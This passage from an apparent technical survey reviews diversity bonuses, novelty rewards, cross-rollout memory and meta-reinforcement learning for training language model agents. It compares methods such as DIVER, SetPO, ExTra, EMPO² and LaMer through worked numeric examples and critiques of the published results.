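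Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, got good results from simple text comparisons. Their method, DIVER, measures diversity in two ways. Textual diversity is 1 minus BLEU, a standard score for overlap in wording, averaged over the other responses in the group. Equational diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

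Before designing a bonus, researchers sampled twice as many responses as they needed and trained one model on the most varied half and another on the least varied half. The model trained on the most varied half scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

DIVER adds a tenth of the diversity score to the reward, but only for correct responses. It also caps the score at 0.65 and lowers its weight during training. When the researchers gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became very long and accuracy collapsed. A length penalty stopped the growth in length but did not restore accuracy.

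The cap may undo much of the textual measure's effect. Responses from the trained model had an average textual diversity of 0.70, so a typical one was already above the cap. Correct responses above the cap all get the same bonus, however unusual they are. Equational diversity averaged 0.48, leaving more room for differences.

Using both measures, DIVER raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score to 43.1%, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a looser limit on unlikely tokens and 41.8% for the best rival exploration method. Average pass@32 was 70.5%, up from 67.6% with the GRPO variant. Yet the GRPO variant's responses were more varied than DIVER's in wording, in formulas and on two measures based on internal representations, so DIVER's advantage can't come simply from more variety. Hu and colleagues suggest that DIVER keeps exploration under control while the GRPO variant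 drifts towards randomness.

### Does DIVER's bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Hu and colleagues claim that their bonus can't change which policy is best. They rely on potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999 that adds rewards to guide learning and later takes them back. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A rise in potential earns a reward, and a later fall costs the agent the same amount, apart from discounting. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total over an episode of T steps:

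G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

where G is the original return, s_0 is the first state and s_T is the last. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of policy. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the other extra term shrinks to nothing. In a task that does end, it remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the requirement that this leftover must not depend on the agent's actions, which designers usually ensure by giving every final state a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, whom Hu and colleagues cite for their approach, warn that a non-zero potential there could change the best policy.

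DIVER's potential is the diversity of the text so far. The prompt has a diversity of zero, so the total bonus is γ^T times the diversity of the finished response. The theorem requires this term to be zero, which would make the total bonus zero. GRPO uses only the total for each rollout, so a bonus that met the theorem's condition would have no effect on training.

The mistake in the proof is in the last step. The proof compares each state's value with the value of the next and treats the finished response like any other state. This works only if the finished response has a value of minus its weighted diversity, but its value is zero because no reward can be earned after the last token.

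The bonus can therefore favour a worse method. Suppose a common method solves a problem 60% of the time and has a diversity score of 0.2, while a rare one solves it 58% of the time and has a score of 0.65. Under DIVER's rule, the average reward is 0.60 × 1.02 = 0.612 for the common method and 0.58 × 1.065 = 0.618 for the rare one. Training then reinforces the less reliable method more strongly, at least until it becomes common.

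A rollout's bonus also depends on other rollouts, which is a problem because the potential in the original theorem depends only on the state, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes. DIVER's state contains the prompt and the text so far but not the other rollouts, so the same response can earn different bonuses in different groups. That alone need not break the guarantee. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a potential can change over time without altering the best policy, provided it is zero at the end. One could treat the other rollouts as fixed within each group but changing between groups.

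But DIVER's final potential isn't zero, and the other rollouts come from the same model, so the bonus depends on the policy as a whole. Suppose two completely different methods always work. A model that always uses one of them has a diversity of 0, while a model that picks between them at random averages 0.5. The best policy under DIVER's bonus therefore has to randomise here, whereas an ordinary decision problem of this kind, with a fixed reward for each action in each state, has at least one best policy that doesn't. The bonus changes the goal of training, though that may be what a designer wants.

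### Two ways to use embedding similarity

Other methods compare responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each reward by the response's total similarity to the whole group, including itself:

new reward = reward / Σ s(o_i, o_j)

If three identical correct responses share nothing with the rest of the group, each gets a third of a point, so together they earn as much as one unique correct response. The researchers argue that a model samples its most probable solutions too often, and that dividing by similarity roughly corrects for this.

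Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, instead add a credit to the advantage. They compute each response's average similarity m to the others, average −log(1 + m) over the group, and credit each response with how much this average falls when they remove that response. The credit therefore reflects both how unusual a response is and how it affects the others' average similarity. They prove that a response's credit always falls when it becomes more similar to any other response.

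To compare the rules, take a group of four. Two rollouts are correct and use the same method, one is correct by another method, and the fourth is wrong and unlike the rest. If similarity is 1 within a method and 0 otherwise, the advantages are:

| Rule | Correct, common method | Correct, rare method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| TJPO, average distance, weight 0.3 | +0.28 | +0.88 | −1.43 |
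| DARLING | +0.08 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| DIVER without its cap | +0.55 | +0.62 | −1.73 |
| DRA-GRPO | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| SetPO, weight 1 | +0.43 | +0.70 | −1.61 |

(TJPO's row leaves out GiGPO's comparison of individual actions. DARLING's numbers are smaller partly because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) DRA-GRPO stops reinforcing the common correct method, while DIVER hardly distinguishes it from the rare one. Because the wrong rollout is unusual, TJPO and SetPO discourage it less than GRPO does.

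DRA-GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 73.4% to 74.3%. The smaller model improved most on AIME 2024, where the gain amounts to two of the exam's 30 problems. The researchers report only accuracy on single attempts, so they don't show whether the trained models solve problems in more varied ways.

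There is more evidence for SetPO. Over five random seeds, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate from 47.2% to 52.8% when added to GRPO, and from 51.7% to 53.8% when added to DAPO. The gain may be smaller with DAPO because DAPO discards groups whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, and in those groups SetPO's credit is the only training signal. On Countdown, the number of problems the model solved in at least two different ways rose from 351 to 415. This count directly measures useful variety, since each solution is a calculation that a program can check.

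### Who decides what counts as different

Two solutions can use the same method in different words, or reach the same answer by different methods. The designers of a bonus have to decide which of these differences to reward. If they measure difference with embeddings, the result depends on a model trained for other purposes, which may respond to tone as much as to mathematics. In the DRA-GRPO paper's example of two very different solutions, one reads like thinking aloud, with self-corrections, while the other sets out its notation and then checks the result. A bonus for such differences could teach a model to vary its style while repeating its method.

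For writing tasks, DARLING relies on people to decide which responses are equivalent. For mathematics, Li and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label pairs of solutions, then trained a smaller model on those labels. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a language model as a judge during training to group all the rollouts for a problem by overall plan, ignoring differences in wording. It then gives correct rollouts a larger advantage if few others share their plan. Grouping by plan comes closest to what a mathematician would call a different solution. But the method gets no signal about variety if the judge puts every rollout in one group, and it would reward rewording if the judge treated rewordings as new plans.

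In TJPO, the designer explicitly specifies which actions or places should vary. This is easier to inspect than an embedding, and the resulting variety is easier to use, as in the household tasks with blocked locations. The designer must also know in advance which differences will matter. That is feasible for routes through a house but much harder for proofs, where the most valuable new approach may be one nobody thought to describe.

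### A record that lasts for one group

All these methods measure novelty only against the current group. A classifier or embedding model may stay the same throughout training, but it keeps no record of earlier attempts. So the same few solutions can earn the same bonuses at every step, as with RepExp and the batch penalty.

The return also stops at the end of each rollout, though SetPO and TJPO come close to an exception. Both base a rollout's credit on what it adds to the group's diversity, so a rollout loses credit for making others less distinctive, which doesn't happen with an answer-count bonus. Since the rollouts in a group run in parallel, however, none can read or respond to another. The model can learn to spread its attempts over several methods, but it can use one attempt to prepare for the next only when attempts run in sequence and information passes between them.

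## Memories kept from one rollout to the next

The training program can use a record kept from one rollout to the next to calculate rewards, as Song and colleagues did with their table of answer counts. The model never sees such a record, so the record affects later rollouts only through the bonuses they earn. Alternatively, the model can read the record during its next attempt, so what it found out in one rollout can change what it does in the next, even if its weights stay the same.

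### A bonus for correct solutions unlike the stored ones

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, keep a separate memory of correct solutions for each training problem. (DIVER has a different lead author with the same surname.) They turn each solution into an embedding and give a new correct solution the bonus

b = 1 − similarity to the closest stored solution

ExTra gives no bonus to a wrong solution, however unusual it is. It adds the bonus b, with a weight of 1, to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the correctness rewards, so the bonus is the only training signal in a group where every rollout is correct.

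Hu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the bonus equals the increase in the number of solution types that the memory covers. Suppose the model can solve a problem by algebra, with a diagram or by checking cases. Two correct solutions have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same type and 0 otherwise. Starting from an empty memory, a series of rollouts might go like this:

| Rollout | Types already in memory | Bonus | Types covered afterwards |
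|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, algebra | none | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, algebra | algebra | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, diagram | algebra | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, diagram | algebra | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, cases | algebra, diagram | 1 | 3 |
| Correct, algebra | all three | 0 | 3 |

The bonuses add up to 3, one for each type, and after that the problem has no more to give.

The proof assumes that solutions arrive one at a time and that the memory never loses a type, but neither is true in training. ExTra compares each solution with the other correct ones in its group as well as with the memory, so if two rollouts in a group are the first to use the diagram method, each matches the other and neither gets a bonus. The memory holds only the six most recent correct solutions to a problem, and a group has six rollouts, so if all six are correct, they replace the whole memory for that problem.

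Suppose five rollouts in such a group use algebra and one uses a diagram. On the first visit, the diagram solution gets an advantage of +1 and the others get 0. If the next visit produces the same mix, the diagram solution matches the stored one and gets nothing, whereas a bonus based only on the current group would reward it again. If the visit after that produces only algebra, the diagram drops out of memory and will count as new when it next appears. On easy problems, then, ExTra rewards the return of a method the model hasn't used recently more than it rewards steady variety.

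### Restarting from a failed attempt

The novelty bonus can't help when every rollout in a group is wrong. For those problems, ExTra stores the openings of failed solutions in a second memory. ExTra then picks one opening, appends it to the problem and adds the result to a later training batch as a new prompt.

The success rate from scratch is an average over all the openings the model might write, so some openings must be better than average unless all are equally good. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time from scratch but 5% of the time from a certain opening, starting from that opening raises the chance of at least one success in six rollouts from about 6% to 26%. Good openings are hard to find without knowing the answer. ExTra favours openings that the model wrote with low entropy, meaning that most of the probability at each step was on a few possible next tokens.

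Hu and colleagues tested this rule on 600 openings from 22 problems, sampling 16 continuations per opening. Within a problem, the correlation between entropy and success was −0.23, which is weak but stronger than the correlation for any of the 20 other measures they tried, including several that used the correct answer.

When a continuation succeeds, ExTra trains the model only on the new tokens. The rollout that the opening came from gets no credit, although the success depended on it. In the tree search of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, an early step gets credit for all the rollouts that pass through it.

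### What ExTra changed

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| ExTra (both) | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the novelty bonus. Restarts alone slightly reduced coverage, perhaps because they kept returning the model to similar openings, but they helped when the bonus supplied more varied ones. DAPO reached a pass@16 of only 63.6%, even though it sampled almost three times as many prompts.

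Most of the 6.8-point gain in coverage comes from two small exams. ExTra solved six more problems than GRPO on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025, and these nine problems account for 5 of those points. A second model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 1.0 point on pass@1 and 2.6 points on pass@16.

ExTra is also sensitive to the bonus weight. Halving it reduced pass@1 to 48.2% and pass@16 to 68.2%, and multiplying it by five pushed both below GRPO's scores. Measuring novelty by four-word sequences instead of embeddings gave nearly the same pass@1, 51.0%, but a pass@16 of only 68.2%. However, the embeddings add about 200 seconds to each training step.

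None of these experiments removes the stored solutions while keeping the comparison within the group. The results are good evidence that rewarding unusual correct solutions helps, but they don't show that remembering earlier ones does.

### Tips the model writes for itself

An agent in a text-based science game is told to turn on a red light bulb, and to focus on the bulb first. It starts in a hallway with no bulb, tries to focus on the bulb anyway, and fails the task. It does the same in the next rollout. If every rollout in the group fails this way, GRPO does not correct the mistake.

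*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMPO², in which the model writes a one-sentence tip after each rollout about what happened and how far it was from finishing. The program stores the tip with the rollout's score. At each step of later rollouts, it searches the memory for tips from similar situations and shows the model up to ten of the highest-scoring ones. In the light bulb example, the agent wrote in a tip that it had looked for the bulb in the hallway without finding it, and in the next rollout it went to the workshop.

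Liu and colleagues want the model to eventually manage without the memory, so they use tips in only about a quarter of training iterations. In about a third of those iterations, they train the model as usual with the tips still in its prompt, which teaches it to use them. In the rest, they delete the tips from the prompt before the update but keep the actions and their advantages.

Suppose the agent goes to the workshop 80% of the time when it has read the tip and 5% of the time when it hasn't. If a rollout with the tip succeeds, the second kind of update raises the 5%. The model learns to do without the tip what it did with it, but only to the extent that the action was rewarded. This training can collapse because very unlikely tokens produce very large updates, so EMPO² ignores tokens that the model would almost never write without tips. This limits what the model can learn from tips, since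 a tip is most valuable when it leads to an action the model would never have tried alone.

### The novelty reward in EMPO²

EMPO² also gives a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It keeps a list of distinct states and compares each new one with the list. The reward is

r = 1/n

where n is the number of similar past states, presumably including the current one. The first visit earns 1, the second 0.5 and the fourth 0.25. A hundred visits to the same kind of state would earn about 5 in total, compared with about 19 under the usual 1/√n.

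Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the list carries over between rollouts. If it does, the novelty reward for entering the workshop shrinks as training goes on. If the list starts empty each time, the agent gets the full reward in every rollout. The tips do carry over, so EMPO² could have a lasting memory for the model to read and a short-lived one for computing the novelty reward.

### How much EMPO² improved

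The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on ScienceWorld, a set of elementary-school experiments in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They tested the EMPO² model without tips. Reflexion, an older method, stores similar notes but never trains the model, and GiGPO is the version of GRPO that also compares individual actions:

| Method | ScienceWorld, average score | WebShop, average score | WebShop, success rate |
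|---|---|---|---|
| No training or memory | −61.3 | 26.4 | 7.8% |
| Reflexion | 17.1 | 58.1 | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 79.3 | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | – | 86.2 | 75.2% |
| EMPO² | 75.9 | 88.3 | 76.9% |

EMPO² improves on GRPO by 128.6% on ScienceWorld and 11.3% on WebShop. The first percentage is exaggerated because ScienceWorld scores run from −100 to 100. If the scale were shifted to run from 0 to 200, the improvement would be 32%, which is still large. EMPO² got a perfect score on seven of the 18 ScienceWorld tasks reported and did worse than GRPO on only one. On WebShop, it beat GiGPO by about two points, which is less than the variation between runs.

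Both kinds of update with tips seem to matter, since leaving out either one made the agent learn less on two ScienceWorld tasks. On a paint-mixing task, EMPO² did hardly better than GRPO when the researchers used tips in only a tenth of iterations. Removing the novelty reward on the same task made the agent stop improving at a lower level. Halving the reward, doubling it or replacing it with Random Network Distillation changed how smoothly the agent learned but not the level it finally reached.

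The trained agent also got better at using tips in unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues moved agents from one ScienceWorld task to another, froze their weights and let them accumulate tips. The EMPO² agents improved by an average of 136% within ten steps, while the GRPO agents improved in some cases and failed to adapt in others. The researchers tested only three such transfers and call the finding preliminary.

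### Does a good tip earn anything?

EMPO² trains the model to act on tips, but its published algorithm doesn't directly train the model to write good ones. In each iteration, the agents finish their rollouts, then the model writes its tips and the program adds them to the memory. The program then updates the model, using a formula that covers only the actions taken during the rollouts. The words of the tips are not among those actions, so they have no advantage. The model's tips can still change during training, but only because the same weights produce both the tips and the actions.

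A tip's score is the score of the rollout it describes, so the score doesn't measure how the tip affects later rollouts that read it. The tip's place in the list doesn't change, whether it helps or hurts those rollouts.

The actions in a rollout don't get credit for later successes either. An agent might spend all its steps searching the building, find the bulb and the battery, and run out of time with a score of 0. If its tip then lets the next agent finish the task and score 100, the first agent's return is still 0, plus any novelty reward for reaching new states. The agent receives that reward immediately, and the amount is the same whether or not a later agent uses what it found.

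### A record of the code that has run

Websites offer an unusually exact way to measure novelty, because a browser can report which parts of a site's code have run. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to teach an agent to explore web applications. Its method, JAMEL, counts the lines, branches, statements and functions that have run at least once. A step gets a reward of 1 if the count goes up and 0 if it doesn't, so running one new line gets the same reward as opening a new part of the application.

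Each exploration session contains several episodes. After each episode, the browser returns to the application's start page, but the record of executed code remains. The agent earns a reward the first time it opens a menu, but not when it opens the same menu again in the next episode. Rewards therefore become rarer during a session, and the agent has to find longer sequences of actions to reach code that hasn't run.

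To avoid repeating itself, the agent needs a record of what it has already tried. A full history of web pages soon becomes very long, so JAMEL compresses it. A frozen model with 2 billion parameters encodes each past page and the action taken there as a single list of 2,048 numbers. A small trained layer converts this list into a memory token, which the main model processes like a word. After 30 steps, the main model's input consists of 30 memory tokens and the current page. The memory covers the whole session, including earlier episodes.

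JAMEL uses a lasting record of executed code to determine the rewards and lasting memory tokens to inform the agent's next action. The agent never sees the record, but it can infer roughly what the record contains from its memory. This is close to the remedy in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, which was to show the agent the record that sets its bonus.

### Training JAMEL by imitation

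Tian and colleagues use JAMEL's novelty reward to choose which actions the model should copy, not for reinforcement learning. They had a general-purpose language model explore 86 web applications with its full history in view, and kept each episode up to the last step that ran new code. For example, if an eight-step episode runs new code at steps 1, 2 and 5, JAMEL learns from steps 1 to 5. Steps 3 and 4 earned no reward but may have led to step 5. This left 24,000 training samples, from which the main model learned to produce the recorded action given the current page and the memory tokens.

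The test used ten applications that were not in the training data, with 50 steps in each:

| Agent | Steps that ran new code | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 5.9 | 5,864 |
| MAI-UI | 8.4 | 5,960 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with screenshots | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| JAMEL | 20.7 | 2,122 |

JAMEL explored about as well as a Gemini model that could read its full history, using about a twentieth of the input. The comparison with the other two agents is less informative because their developers built them to carry out tasks, whereas JAMEL had learned from thousands of examples of exploration. Tian and colleagues also didn't test JAMEL with its memory removed, so the results don't separate the benefit of remembering from that of imitating a good explorer. JAMEL did worst on crowded pages such as those of the shopping site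 Pinduoduo, where it kept clicking on things behind a pop-up window.

The filter can credit an action for something that happens later in the same episode, as with steps 3 and 4 in the example, but not for something that happens in a later episode. If one episode runs no new code but its contents help the agent find some in the next, JAMEL discards the first and keeps the second.

Reinforcement learning could change that. Tian and colleagues define the goal of exploration as the total novelty over a stretch of interaction, and suggest reinforcement learning as future work. If developers trained an agent to maximize that total over a whole session, an action in one episode would get credit for new code in later ones, much as in the non-episodic return of Burda and colleagues. Unlike the game-playing agents, this agent would also carry its memory through each reset, so it could learn to use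 one episode to find out where to look in the next. As published, JAMEL has the lasting record and the memory, but it isn't trained on a return that spans episodes.

### Starting afresh in every episode

Dupty and colleagues' penalty for repeated messages shows how much an agent can gain without remembering earlier episodes. Each repeat subtracts a fortieth of the reward for success, so an agent that receives 20 messages in an episode, 12 of them distinct, loses a fifth of that reward.

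To isolate the penalty's effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents with the same settings for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. They tested both in ALFWorld, the household game, in rooms neither had seen. For the agent trained with the penalty, 37% of steps produced a repeated message, versus 62% for the other agent. It also visited 6.9 different locations per episode, versus 4.9, and found the object it needed in 86% of episodes, versus 65%.

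After longer training, their agent succeeded in 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. The WebShop figure is slightly above the 76.9% of EMPO², even though the agent's model has 1.5 billion parameters and EMPO² used one with 7 billion. The two teams used different training algorithms, so these results don't show which approach to exploration is better, but they suggest that an agent can do well on WebShop without a lasting memory.

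A household agent has good reason to forget where it has looked, because the apple may be in the fridge today even if it wasn't yesterday. A record like JAMEL's would give no reward for looking there again. JAMEL is meant to cover as much of one application as possible, so the agent gains nothing by reopening a menu. Whether revisiting is useful also determined the choice between lifelong and episodic bonuses in simpler agents.

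### Who gets credit when a memory is useful

The three questions from the older curiosity research have different answers for each method:

| Method | How long the novelty record lasts | Which rewards count towards an action | How earlier rollouts affect later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExTra | The six latest correct solutions to each problem | Those of its own rollout | Stored solutions reduce later bonuses, and stored openings become later prompts |
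| EMPO² | Not specified | Those of its own rollout | Later rollouts read the tips |
| JAMEL | A session of several episodes | None directly; the model imitates each episode up to its last new step | Code that has run earns nothing later, and later episodes read the memory tokens |
| Dupty and colleagues' penalty | One episode | Those of its own episode | Only through changes to the weights |

In the first three methods, the memory lets one rollout help or hinder another, so an agent can prepare for later rollouts, but no action gains or loses credit for these effects. Some agents with a lasting memory have no training incentive at all. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, MSCE, which builds up a library of skills over many episodes but never updates the language model.

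In *MemHarness* (2026), an agent retrieves old experiences, rewrites them to fit the current task and then acts. If the agent succeeds, the retrieval and rewriting steps receive the same advantage as its actions. This trains the agent to use its memory well, but the earlier episodes that supplied the experiences receive no reward for supplying them.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model for the reflections it writes, but only for their effect on a single retry. After an unsuccessful attempt, the model writes a reflection and tries the same task again. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward, so the model learns to write useful ones. If the second attempt goes well, the reflection also enters a lasting memory and can guide reflections on later tasks, but it earns no further reward for doing so.

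*Learning to Remember* (2026) extends the credit to a longer series of sessions. Its agent stores information in some sessions and answers questions in others. Each storing session receives the average result of all the question sessions in the same series, plus a smaller reward for using its tools correctly. The agent is therefore rewarded for notes that help it answer questions in other sessions.

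The clearest contrast with EMPO² is SAGE, from *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The agent does two similar tasks in a row and can save pieces of code from the first as skills to use in the second. It gets a reward of 1 for each task it completes successfully. If it succeeds at both and uses a skill from the first task in the second, the reward for each task increases by 1.

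In a group of four such pairs where every task succeeds but only one pair reuses a skill, the rewards for the first task are 2, 1, 1 and 1. SAGE subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the first attempt in the pair that reused a skill gets an advantage of +0.75 and the other three get −0.25. With an ordinary correctness reward, all four would have got an advantage of zero, because they did equally well on the first task. The difference comes entirely from the second task. SAGE's library starts empty for each pair, so its memory is much shorter than EMPO²'s, but unlike EMPO², it trains the agent to prepare for a later task.

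## Training on reward from several attempts in a row

SAGE rewards only one kind of preparation, saving a skill for the next task. A more general method gives an agent several attempts at one task, lets it see its earlier attempts, and counts the reward from later attempts towards the actions in earlier ones. The designer doesn't have to specify which kinds of preparation to reward, because any early action that raises a later score earns credit. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because it trains how an agent learns new tasks.

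### Two episodes in the same maze

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) defined a trial as a series of episodes in one fixed environment. In their hardest experiment, each trial consisted of two episodes in the same randomly generated maze, with the target in the same place. The agent was a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state that it updates as it acts. This state carried over from the first episode to the second, then reset before the next trial, which used a different maze.

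The return covered the whole trial, so the best strategy was to search the maze efficiently in the first episode, remember where the target was, and go straight there in the second. The trained agents mostly did this, although they occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again. In small mazes, their successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second.

The network's weights don't change during a trial, so whatever the agent learns about a maze is in its internal state. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights slowly, over many trials, until the network can learn quickly within one. (Hence the name, which is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning".)

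A return that rewards exploration doesn't guarantee that training will find the best way to explore. With 500 pulls on 50 simulated slot machines, the RL² agent won 439 on average, compared with 464 for a near-optimal method designed by hand. The same network matched that method when trained to imitate it, so reinforcement learning had failed to find a better strategy that the network was capable of.

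### Rewarding only the final attempt

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a more serious failure in a grid game where the effects of coloured tiles change from task to task. RL² agents consistently found one goal square and then stopped exploring. The paper's variant, E-RL², treats some early attempts as exploration and counts their rewards as zero in the return. The agent still sees those rewards as it plays, so it can learn from them. E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods compared on this game, though its early results varied the most between runs.

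Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task. A familiar method scores 0.4 every time. Exploring scores nothing on the first attempt but reveals a method that scores 1 on the second. The credit for the first attempt depends on the rule:

| What counts towards the first attempt | Familiar method | Exploring | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.4 | 0 | Familiar method |
| Its own reward plus 0.6 of the second | 0.64 | 0.6 | Familiar method |
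| Its own reward plus 0.9 of the second | 0.76 | 0.9 | Exploring |
| Both rewards in full | 0.8 | 1 | Exploring |
| Only the second reward | 0.4 | 1 | Exploring |

An agent may never learn to explore, even when exploring leads to a higher return, because exploring gives no reward until the agent can use what it finds, while the familiar method gives 0.4 immediately. Ignoring the first reward removes that incentive to stay with the familiar method. However, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the agent then receives rewards less often.

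*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training models to search for solutions within their reasoning (a "Meta Chain-of-Thought") and applies this distinction to language models. One of its examples is RLEF, a training method for programming. The model writes a program, sees how it does on public tests and revises it, up to a limit. The reward depends only on how the final program does on hidden tests. RLEF raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on new problems from 27.5% to 40.1%. In the RLEF experiments, a model trained with only one attempt per problem did worse than the model without this training when both could draw many samples.

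The other example is SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its own mathematics. Rewarding both of the model's two attempts led it to settle on greedy behaviour and stop exploring. SCoRe therefore first rewards only the second attempt, and rewards both attempts in a later stage.

### How LaMer credits a failed attempt

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole-trial return to language model agents. Its method, LaMer, allows up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting state. In MineSweeper, for example, the mines stay in place, so losing a game shows the agent where one of them is. A success ends the trial. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, with a plan for the next attempt. By default, its next prompt includes the reflection and a record of the failed attempt.

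The return for an action in attempt n is

G = g_n + γ · g_{n+1} + γ² · g_{n+2}

where g_n is the reward still to come in the current attempt, the other terms are the rewards from any later attempts, and γ is the cross-episode discount. Jiang and colleagues normally set γ to 0.6. If a success is worth 1 (they used 10) and we ignore a separate discount within each attempt, the credits are:

| Trial | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
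|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | – | – |
| Failure, success | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| Failure, failure, success | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Three failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount of 0, a failed attempt would get no credit whatever happened next.

The later rewards also provide a training signal where ordinary GRPO has none. Suppose four trials of the same puzzle all begin with a failure, and one of them succeeds on the second attempt. Judged only on their own rewards, the four first attempts would tie. With the cross-episode return, they are worth 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO's formula gives an advantage of +1.73 to the first and −0.58 to each of the others. If the second attempt succeeded by luck, the failure before it didn't deserve its credit, but over many trials the credit should go mainly to failures that reveal something useful.

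LaMer also trains the model to write better reflections by rewarding each one according to how the next attempt turns out. EMPO² does not reward its tips this way. LaMer's reward does not depend on whether the reflection is logical. One reflection from a trained MineSweeper agent contradicts itself by recommending a cell because it is not next to any revealed cell, then supporting the choice with the number in a revealed cell next to it.

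### Success within three attempts

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on Sokoban, MineSweeper and WebShop. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, which LaMer also used, but with the cross-episode return. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
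| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The GiGPO agents in this table could not see their earlier attempts, so they had little chance of improving. When Jiang and colleagues gave them the same memory as LaMer, they solved 47.9% of Sokoban tasks, 60.4% of MineSweeper tasks and 74.0% of WebShop tasks within three attempts. LaMer still leads by 8, 14 and 15 points in this fairer comparison. Without further training, the original model solved about 12% of tasks at best, even when prompted to reflect after each failure.

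LaMer's agents also played in more varied ways than the ordinary agents, although they received no reward for variety. The untrained model's play was even more varied, but it rarely succeeded.

### Do the agents sacrifice their first attempt?

LaMer's first-attempt success was 8 points lower than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and 6 points lower on WebShop. Under LaMer's return, this is a good trade. If a success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer's MineSweeper results are worth

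0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 ≈ 0.60

per trial, compared with 0.54 for GiGPO. If only first attempts counted, GiGPO would be ahead by 0.52 to 0.44. An agent can't gain by throwing away a certain win, since a delayed success is worth at most 0.6. But it can gain from a move that makes an immediate win slightly less likely and a later one much more likely.

A simpler explanation for the drop is that LaMer's agents had a third as much practice as GiGPO's at first attempts, when there are no notes to read. To keep the number of attempts equal, the researchers sampled 24 independent attempts per task for GiGPO but only eight trials of up to three attempts for LaMer.

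The drop also didn't appear with a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It succeeded on its first attempt more often with LaMer than with GiGPO (47.7% compared with 39.1% on MineSweeper, and 17.6% compared with 5.9% on Sokoban). On balance, the results are weak evidence that the agents sacrifice early attempts. A better test would be to train agents that differ only in their cross-episode discount and compare their first attempts. Jiang and colleagues varied the discount, but they discuss only its effect on success within three attempts.

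### Discount, memory and unfamiliar tasks

A higher discount did not always help. Intermediate values such as 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, while MineSweeper did better with 0.9.

What the agent could see from earlier attempts mattered more. These are success rates within three attempts:

| What the prompt includes | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of earlier attempts | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
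| Reflections | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both (the default) | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

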